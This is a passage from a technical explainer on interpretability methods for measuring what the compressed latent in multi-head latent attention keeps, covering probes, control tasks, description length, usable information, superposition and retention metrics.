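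Without the penalty, replacing every latent $c$ with $Mc$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, does not change what a linear probe can predict, because the weights $A M^{-1}$ give exactly the same predictions as $A$ did before. The spectrum lacks this useful property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats stability under such changes of coordinates as a requirement for any family of probes. The penalty weakens this stability because it discourages the large weights a probe needs to read a direction in which the latents hardly vary. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore rescale every dimension to the same standard deviation before training. This removes the effect of each dimension's scale, but not the effect of mixing dimensions.

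A probe's accuracy is also more informative than its weights. Suppose one coordinate contains a signal plus noise and another contains the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, even though the classes differ only in the first. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the median cosine between their probes' weights and the direction along which the classes differed was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Researchers who want that direction should use the difference between the class means.

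### Parameters and training tokens

A linear probe on $d$-dimensional vectors has $K(d+1)$ parameters, or roughly the dimension times the number of classes. S and colleagues' 12,800 tokens leave 10,240 for training, and their latent has 128 dimensions, which gives the following counts:

| Property | Classes | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character | 2 | 258 | 40 |
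| Part of speech | 7 | 903 | 11 |
| Position, in 16 bins | 16 | 2,064 | 5 |
| Identity of the token, or of the next one | 32,768 | 4,227,072 | 0.002 |

The two-class probe cannot memorise its training set. It separates the classes with a flat boundary, which in 128 dimensions can produce every possible labelling of at most 129 points. For points in general position with random labels, the chance of a perfect fit is one half at 258 points and negligible at 10,240. If the probe fits its training data well, the latents must have some regular relation to the labels.

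The 32,768-class probe, by contrast, has over 400 parameters for every training token. If each training token belonged to a different class, the researcher could copy each training latent into the probe's row for its class. RMSNorm gives all latents the same length, apart from its learned constants, which a probe can undo. A vector's dot product with itself is larger than with any other vector of the same length, so this probe would classify every training token correctly without having learned any general rule.

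Many words recur in real text, so a row often has to serve several latents, but the probe still has too little training data. At most 10,240 of the 32,768 classes can appear in training, so the probe has no examples of the rest. If a word occurs only in the held-out passages, the probe will almost certainly get it wrong, however clearly the latent encodes it. A low score may therefore mean that the information is missing or that the probe saw too few examples. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) likewise lists the need for more training data among the drawbacks of large probes.

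### Control tasks

A probe tested on held-out passages can't benefit from memorised latents, but it can still benefit from memorised words. If "table" is a noun throughout the training passages, a probe that recognises the word can label it correctly in new passages, even if the model has no general representation of nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, using news text annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. The highest possible score is the share of test tokens whose words appeared in training, plus lucky guesses on the others. They defined selectivity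 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The non-linear probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at learning random ones. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Dropout randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training. It was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

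The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags is also high. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, so this probe has about 46,000 parameters. It was trained on about 950,000 tokens, or about 20 per parameter, which is nearly twice the ratio for S and colleagues' part-of-speech probe. A large training set does not rule out memorisation, because a few frequent words make up much of any text and the probe has to learn only one tag for each. S and colleagues report no control task, so it is unclear how much their probes gained from memorisation.

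Control tasks can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% vs. 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe predict both the real and the random tags.

This explanation implies that control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, confirmed this by comparing control accuracy on a trained GPT-2 with control accuracy after randomly resetting its weights. Accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer. They also tested a prompting method, which trains a prefix for the input so that the model itself outputs the label, and its accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

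Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret when a researcher compares a latent with the uncompressed vector. If the down-projection makes words harder to identify, accuracy on random tags will fall, possibly by more than accuracy on the real tags. Selectivity would then rise after the bottleneck even though the property had become harder to read. Reporting both accuracies, not only their difference, reveals such a case.

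### The argument for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be weak. They take the purpose of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a label $T$ and a vector $R$, which is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

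$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the vector, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss. The gap between the loss and the remaining uncertainty measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A probe with lower loss therefore gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a vector encoding the property.

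They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since knowing a language partly means remembering its words. They find control tasks unnatural because a control task gives a word like "love" the same tag every time, even though it can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves such a task as well as any model can, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at looking things up.

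In one disputed case, Hewitt and Liang's non-linear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." They suspected that the probe was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" in a way that ELMo does not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the stronger probe still made fewer mistakes overall and is therefore less likely to mislead.

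They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, that a perfect probe would measure how predictable the labels are from the text and reveal nothing about the model. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle the vectors contain all the information in the sentence. The same reasoning applies to a bottleneck. There are only countably many possible texts, so different contexts still have different latents after compression from 512 dimensions to 128, unless training has made latents coincide. In exact arithmetic, the latent would have as much mutual information with every property as the uncompressed vector does, and a perfect probe would show no loss from the bottleneck.

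Real probes can also miss information that is present, so a strong probe's failure to find a property doesn't prove that the property is absent. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more information multilingual BERT's vectors contain than simple word vectors that ignore context, training 50 deep probes for each estimate. For part of speech, the estimated difference was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in the other six. The true difference can't be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word. They attribute the negative estimates to limited training data.

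Pimentel and colleagues concede that many researchers want to know how easily a model's later parts could extract a property, and they call for a better definition of ease. The strongest probe is appropriate for showing that a property is present at all, but showing that it is accessible requires a restricted probe. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) suggests restricting the probe to the same form as the component that reads the vector.

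For MLA, this principle supports using linear probes, because a head's values and, for a given query, its content scores are linear in the latent. However, a linear probe is somewhat more powerful than a single head because it can use all 128 dimensions of the latent, while the content part of a head's key in S and colleagues' model has only 48. It also misses information that only the later, non-linear layers can extract.

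Current advice mostly favors simple probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them along with a comparison with random representations, and advises caution when only a non-linear probe succeeds. It cites a 2025 result by Sutter and others that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even an untrained network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead proposes weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The choice between simple and complex probes may matter less for comparisons within a model, since the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher but showed similar trends.

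### Description length

Another approach allows a probe of any size but measures the effort it needs to predict the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the vectors predict the labels well, the sender can use a probe to compress the message. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the message must also include enough bits for the receiver to learn it.

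The online code does this by sending the labels in blocks that end at tokens $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid c_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

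where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ tokens. For example, 1,000 labels from two classes cost 1,000 bits without a probe. Suppose the first 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives every later label a probability of 0.9. Each of the other 900 then costs $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.152$ bits, and the total is about 237 bits. If the probe does no better than a coin toss until it has seen 500 labels and only then reaches 0.9, the total is $100 + 400 + 76 = 576$ bits. The two probes end up equally good, but the second needs more data, which suggests that the vectors encode the property less directly.

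Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which is large enough to memorise well. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

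At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but it needed a much longer code for them. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When the probe's random seed changed, layers 1 and 2 swapped places in accuracy, but their code lengths stayed well apart. Of ten probe designs tested at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had shorter codes for the real tags. A different code, which measures the complexity of the probe's weights directly, gave similar results.

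Researchers still use the method, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). It suits a latent because researchers don't have to decide in advance how simple the probe should be, but the description length depends on the number of tokens, so comparisons need the same data. Small datasets are also a problem. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, which would be ten of S and colleagues' training tokens. With 32,768 classes, a label takes 15 bits to encode without a probe, and a word that the probe has never seen may take more, because training lowers the probability the probe gives it to almost zero.

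*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) connects this idea with mutual information by measuring how much information an ideal learner could extract from a limited amount of data. This quantity is zero with no data and approaches the true mutual information as the data grow. Pimentel and colleagues' measure is therefore the limit with unlimited data, and the values for smaller datasets show how easily a learner can extract the information.

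### Controls for position

A probe can also use shortcuts that have nothing to do with words, such as the position-based one that Mehrafarin and Konstas had to deal with. They recorded a vector for each token that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produced while reasoning through a question. They copied each vector into a run in which the same model had to answer at once, labelled the vector by whether the answer was now correct, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. Earlier work had shown that vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting a vector's position in the reasoning.

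They trained two kinds of control probe with the same settings as the real one. The origin control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, so a probe can learn it only by working out the position. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the vectors at each position. Every position then has its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the individual vectors. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a random successful vector above a random unsuccessful one, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, with 0.5 as chance:

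| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the vectors contain some information about position. The within-position control is the better test of the shortcut, because it measures how much that information helps the probe predict the real labels. It helps only a little, so most of the probe's success must come from something else. However, the Qwen probe clearly failed on causal judgement questions, which the averages don't show. It scored only 0.524, slightly below its origin control.

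The same shuffle would work for latents. S and colleagues' 100 passages of 128 tokens supply up to 100 tokens at each position, and a researcher could shuffle labels among the tokens at each position to measure how much a probe gains from position alone. The shuffle could also be applied to words. Shuffling the real part-of-speech tags among all occurrences of "love" would preserve how often it is a noun or a verb but break the link between tag and context. This would answer Pimentel and colleagues' complaint that control tasks remove ambiguity. If the word alone determines a property, the shuffle changes nothing, and a high score shows only that the probe can recognise the word.

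## Why rank, variance and information are different things

A spectrum gives the number of dimensions and the variance along each, and a probe gives an accuracy. Each of these can be high while another is low, so none of them alone measures how much information a bottleneck keeps.

### Many classes in two dimensions

A 128-dimensional latent may look too narrow to distinguish 32,768 different tokens, but two dimensions are enough. Place $N$ points evenly around a circle of radius 1, one for each class, and let a linear classifier use the same $N$ vectors as its weights:

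$$w_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{N}\right), \qquad w_k^\top w_j = \cos\tfrac{2\pi (k-j)}{N}$$

For the point of class $j$, class $j$ itself scores 1 and every other class scores less, so the classifier gets all $N$ points right. The closest competitors are the two neighbours on the circle, which leaves a margin of

$$1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{N} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{N^2}$$

This is about 0.076 for 16 classes and about 2 in 100 million for 32,768.

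The construction works because no point on a circle lies inside the polygon that the other points form. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) studied the opposite case in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. If a classifier has no constant terms and one class's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape containing them), that class can never get the highest score. They searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that could never score highest and found them in only 13, all translation models. Most of these tokens were rare or noisy. Having far fewer dimensions than classes therefore seldom stops a model from predicting a particular token.

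Low rank does restrict which rankings the scores can produce. With four classes and two dimensions, Grivas and colleagues show that at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. On the circle, the two highest-scoring classes are always neighbours, so two opposite points can never take the first two places. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the dimension also limits how many different sets of $k$ documents a search engine that compares vectors can return as its top results. This limit doesn't affect a part-of-speech probe, which needs only the highest-scoring class, but it could affect an attention head that has to pick out arbitrary sets of earlier tokens.

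In practice, noise and numerical precision limit how many classes the circle can separate. With $N$ classes, each point is $\sin(\pi/N)$ from the nearest class boundary, or 0.195 for 16 classes. If every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 16-class classifier makes about one mistake in 10,000. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it gets about a third of the points wrong.

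With 32,768 classes, the boundary is less than 0.0001 away, and a neighbour's score rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so it ties with the correct class. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the gap between 1 and the next number below it is 0.0039, which is larger than the margin for only 72 classes.

Training a probe would be just as difficult. For the softmax to give the correct class a probability of 0.9, the weights would have to be about 38 times longer for 16 classes and about 160 million times longer for 32,768. Any normal penalty on large weights would prevent that. If each class had its own dimension instead, the margin would be 1 and the nearest boundary would be 0.71 away for any number of classes. Extra dimensions help mainly by keeping classes further apart.

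### Noise can fill every dimension

High rank is poor evidence that a latent carries information about the text. Suppose the 128 coordinates of a latent were independent random numbers with equal variance, unrelated to the text. Their spectrum would be flat, and the participation ratio and other smooth measures of effective rank would be 128, the maximum, but no probe could predict anything about the text from them.

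Adding noise can even raise the effective rank while destroying information. Take a latent whose first coordinate is $+1$ for plural nouns and $-1$ for singular ones, in equal numbers, with zeros everywhere else. Its participation ratio is 1, and it contains one bit about grammatical number. Now add independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to all 128 coordinates. The first has variance 2 and the others have variance 1, so the participation ratio rises to

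$$\frac{(2 + 127)^2}{2^2 + 127} \approx 127$$

The best classifier now identifies the number of only 84% of nouns, and the information falls to about half a bit.

The text and the weights completely determine a language model's latents, so the latents are not noise in this sense. But most of their variance may be irrelevant to the property a researcher cares about, and that variance affects a probe much as noise would.

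### Variance and importance

A direction with low variance can still carry important information. For example, a latent with a total variance of 1 might have a variance of 0.0995 in each of ten directions and 0.005 in an eleventh. Suppose the coordinate along the eleventh direction stores a yes-or-no label as exactly $+0.071$ or $-0.071$. A classifier that checks the sign of this coordinate is always right, although the label accounts for only 0.5% of the variance.

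The first ten principal components hold 99.5% of the variance, and the label's direction holds the other 0.5%. A researcher who keeps the smallest number of components holding at least 99% will therefore keep those ten and drop the label's direction. If the label is independent of the ten components and its two values are equally common, a probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. This result depends on how the 99.5% is distributed. If it were spread evenly over 300 directions, each would hold about 0.33%, and the label's direction would be the first component instead of the last.

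Trained networks contain important directions with little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small feed-forward network to answer two unrelated questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether a particular input was 1, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new lists, using a linear readout of its last hidden layer for each question.

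Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of that layer's variance, and the hard one only about 5%. In one network, the two leading principal components were enough for perfect easy answers, but the hard answers stayed at chance until at least four components were available. When the leading components were removed instead, the hard answers stayed accurate longer than the easy ones.

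Each additional easy feature pushed the hard one further down the spectrum. The hard feature appeared in the third component when the network learned one easy feature, the fourth when it learned two, the fifth with three and the sixth with four. A model that tracks thousands of properties could therefore have useful ones in components very far down the spectrum.

Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the directions they had found. They shifted the hidden vectors along the direction of one feature, which reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input. Its answer about the other feature changed only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift, because the vectors for "odd" and "even" were closer together.

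The researchers traced the imbalance in variance between easy and hard features to two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to get more variance. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, and a network may spread the computation over several intermediate patterns. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but it closed completely only when the researchers also counted the variance due to every pattern of that feature's four inputs.

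Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences from an artificial grammar, a noun's identity explained far more variance near the output than its grammatical number (singular or plural). If a latent follows the same pattern, dropping the directions with the least variance would remove grammatical number before word identity.

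This bias has no simple correction because it sometimes reverses. In one type of image classifier, shape accounted for more of the variance than colour, although the classifier learned colour first. In some small networks, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance when training combined the Adam optimizer with dropout.

Training adjusts a down-projection to improve the model's predictions, so it can strongly transmit a useful direction even if that direction has low variance. The bias toward high-variance directions is more of a problem for researchers who drop the smaller components before running a probe, or who compress a finished model by truncating its activations.

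### What a projection keeps in principle

Information theory sets an upper limit on what any bottleneck can keep. The data processing inequality states that computing a function $t$ of a variable $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with another variable $Y$:

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

The two sides are equal if $t$ gives a different output for every input that occurs, because $X$ can then in principle be worked out from $t(X)$.

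A linear map $W$ to fewer dimensions usually keeps a finite set of inputs distinct, because it gives two inputs $x$ and $x'$ the same output only if every row of $W$ is perpendicular to $x - x'$. If the rows are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero for each pair of inputs, and therefore also zero for the finitely many pairs in the set. Even a random projection from 512 dimensions to one would keep all the inputs distinct.

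This argument alone does not cover trained weights, because they are not random draws. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for trained transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. If the initial weights come from a continuous distribution and the model's components are sufficiently smooth, then with probability one, no two prompts give the same vector at the last token, either before training or after any finite number of gradient steps.

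The proof starts from the squared distance between the vectors of two prompts, treated as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. It then shows that gradient descent cannot move a region of positive volume into the set of weights where the two vectors are the same.

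Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no collisions. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly from the vectors at one layer. It works through the prompt one position at a time, trying tokens at each position until the model's vector matches the recorded one.

The theorem assumes real numbers, and quantization, which rounds values to a small set, can create collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the result to a model's output probabilities, also notes that actual weights and activations have finite precision. But storage space is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a latent of 128 numbers at 16 bits each has 2,048 bits, and identifying one of 32,768 tokens takes only 15.

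A projection can therefore preserve all the Shannon information about a property and still make it much harder to read. Suppose an input consists of a label $y$, which is 0 or 1, and an unrelated digit $n$ from 0 to 9, with all 20 combinations equally likely. A linear classifier can read $y$ directly from its own coordinate. Now compress the input to one number:

$$(y, n) \mapsto n + \tfrac{1}{2} y$$

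The 20 combinations become 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5. These values are all different, so their mutual information with $y$ is still one bit, and $y$ is 1 exactly when the value is not a whole number. However, the two labels now alternate along the line, and a linear classifier can only divide a line at one point, so it gets at most 11 of the 20 combinations right, or 55%.

### Usable information

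Measuring this kind of loss requires a definition of information that depends on who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that a reader is allowed to use. All linear classifiers could be one such family. Each rule $f$ assigns probabilities to the values of $Y$, either with the help of $X$ or without it (written $\varnothing$). The uncertainty that remains is the average loss of the best rule in the family:

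$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](Y)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in loss that comes from having $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

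The family must also include rules that ignore $X$, so that access to $X$ can't make the best prediction worse. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Familiar measures are special cases of usable information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues wanted probes to estimate. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, the result is $R^2$ (the share of the variance of $Y$ that the regression explains) times the variance of $Y$. The score of a linear regression probe therefore already measures usable information.

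Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, anyone could decrypt it, so the encrypted text has as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text. A reader with limited computation can predict almost nothing about those plans until someone decrypts the message. Xu and colleagues describe this increase in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees with that wording, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is only about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and still holds for it.

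Later layers in a network can increase the amount of linearly usable information. If a latent encodes grammatical number by whether two coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, have the same sign, and all four combinations are equally common, the linearly usable information about number is zero. If a later layer multiplies the coordinates, the product is $+1$ when the signs match and $-1$ when they differ, so the linearly usable information rises to one bit.

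A purely linear bottleneck cannot increase what an unrestricted linear classifier can extract. A classifier with weights $A$ on the compressed vector $Wx$ computes $AWx$, so a classifier with weights $AW$ on the original vector $x$ makes the same predictions. MLA's RMSNorm is not linear, so MLA's latent could in principle make a property slightly easier for a linear classifier to extract.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is very hard to estimate for vectors with many dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating usable information. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, provided the family of rules is not too complex.

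The drawback is that every result depends on the choice of family. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. The compressed digit and label above are an example, since a reader that can test for whole numbers loses no information. The claim that a latent "keeps" a property is therefore incomplete unless the readers are specified.

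### More features than dimensions

In the circle example, each input belonged to one class, but a latent has to represent many properties of a token at once. A network can fit more properties into a latent than the latent has dimensions if most of them are absent at any given time. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it with a model that compresses a list $x$ of feature values and then tries to reconstruct it:

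$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

A feature here is any property of the input that the model might represent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

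The pentagon works because ReLU can filter out interference. Neighbouring corners have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring corners have a dot product of $-0.81$. If one feature is active with a value of 1, the model's outputs before the bias and ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and $-0.81$ for each of the other two. A bias of $-0.31$ followed by ReLU sets all four false signals to zero. A linear model can't filter out interference this way, and Elhage and colleagues show that it never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

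*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines the same model with features of equal importance. As long as the model represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can all be perpendicular. If it represents more, the directions have to overlap, and the model may still leave some features out.

An SVD cannot distinguish two features from five. If five features form a regular pentagon in two dimensions, $WW^\top$ is 2.5 times the identity matrix, so both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5}$. Two perpendicular features of equal length would also give two equal singular values. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions as a baseline measure of superposition, which gives 2.5 features per dimension for the pentagon. Computing this measure requires the matrix that maps features to the latent, which is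 known in a toy model but not in a language model.

Linear probes can also fail here. If only one feature is active at a time, a probe can identify each of them, because a straight line can separate any corner of the pentagon from the others, as with the points on the circle. The problem arises when two features can be active together, each with a value of 1. If the corners are numbered in order, features 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly towards corner 2. Feature 2 alone gives a vector of length 1 in the same direction. Features 2 and 4 together, and features 2 and 5 together, give two vectors whose midpoint also lies in that direction, at a length of 0.19. The sum of features 1 and 3 lies between that midpoint and the vector for feature 2 alone, so no linear probe can correctly tell whether feature 2 is active in all four cases.

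The vector for features 1 and 3 therefore lies between vectors for which feature 2 is active, and no flat boundary can separate it from them. But every combination of up to two features gives a different vector, so no Shannon information is lost.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. But the pentagon shows that two dimensions can represent five features even when linear probes recover them imperfectly.

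### Random features and reverse predictivity

A successful probe doesn't show that training organized the vectors around the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026) that a probe can succeed even on a random network. If a network computes enough random non-linear functions of its input, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth property. In their version of this classical result, the number of functions required is inversely proportional to the error allowed, so halving the error takes at most twice as many.

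This applies to the layers before a down-projection, but not directly to the down-projection itself, which is linear and creates no new functions of its input. A probe may succeed on a latent because the residual stream mixes many functions of the text, even if the model never learned to represent the probed property.

To distinguish the two cases, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts a set of properties $z$ from the vector $c$. Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear regression predicts the vector from the properties:

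$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \hat c(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c - \mathbb{E}c \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat c(z)$ is the regression's prediction, so the reverse $R^2$ is the share of the vector's variance that the properties explain. Suppose a 128-dimensional latent has coordinates of equal variance, where two are the properties themselves and the other 126 are unrelated to them. An ordinary probe recovers the properties perfectly, with a forward $R^2$ of 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only $2/128$, or about 0.016.

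Two properties cannot explain more variance than the first two principal components do, so a low share of explained variance is easier to interpret when compared with this ceiling. In the example, the two properties explain $2/128$ of the variance and the ceiling is also $2/128$, so no other two properties could explain more.

They tested the measure in a simulation with two known properties, each a number between $-1$ and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine functions scrambled them, and a network with one hidden layer received the result. Some networks learned to report the two properties through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Others kept their random starting weights. With 1,024 units, the results were:

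| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

An ordinary probe cannot distinguish these networks, since even random networks reached a forward $R^2$ of nearly 1 with only about 100 units. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay raises the reverse score because reading a low-variance direction takes large readout weights. Penalizing those weights favors networks that put the properties in their leading directions.

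The real models tested all process images. In one of them, DINOv3-B/16, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, linear probes recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 after better tuning of the probe's penalty. Random features did surprisingly well at this width but did not match trained ones. The reverse scores were 0.18 and 0.02. It is still unknown whether language models show a similar gap.

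Reverse predictivity measures variance, so a low score is not evidence that a property is unimportant. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature scored about 5% on essentially the same measure, even though the network relied on that feature for perfect answers. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives too little weight to sparse, low-variance or superposed features. In their own results, the forward $R^2$ for positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914 from the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, while the reverse $R^2$ fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

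## Comparing probes before and after the bottleneck

A researcher can test whether a bottleneck keeps a property by probing for it in both the uncompressed vector and the latent. In MLA, the uncompressed vector should be $x_t$, the input to the down-projection, so that only the projection and its normalization separate the two. Both probes need the same tokens, labels and split between training and test passages. Even then, inferring loss from the two scores requires some care.

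### Raw and chance-corrected retention

Let $a_x$ be a probe's accuracy on the uncompressed vector, $a_c$ its accuracy on the latent, and $a_0$ the accuracy of guessing without either. Retention has two forms:

$$R_{\mathrm{raw}} = \frac{a_c}{a_x}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{a_c - a_0}{a_x - a_0}$$

Suppose a yes-or-no property is equally often true and false, and the probe is right 90% of the time before the bottleneck and 60% after it. Raw retention is $0.60/0.90$, or 67%. But guessing is right 50% of the time, so the probe's advantage over guessing falls from 40 points to 10, and the chance-corrected retention is $10/40$, or 25%. Even a latent that contained nothing about the property would have a raw retention of $0.50/0.90$, or 56%.

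This floor depends on the number of classes. With 16 equally common classes, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, and an empty latent would have a raw retention of 7% rather than 56%. A raw retention of 60% would be an almost total loss for the yes-or-no property but a partial loss for the 16-class property, so raw figures for different properties are not comparable.

Research on sparse autoencoders, which approximate each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features, already uses a similar correction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a common metric that measures how much of the model's predictive performance is recovered when a vector is replaced with its approximation, relative to a baseline that removes the vector.

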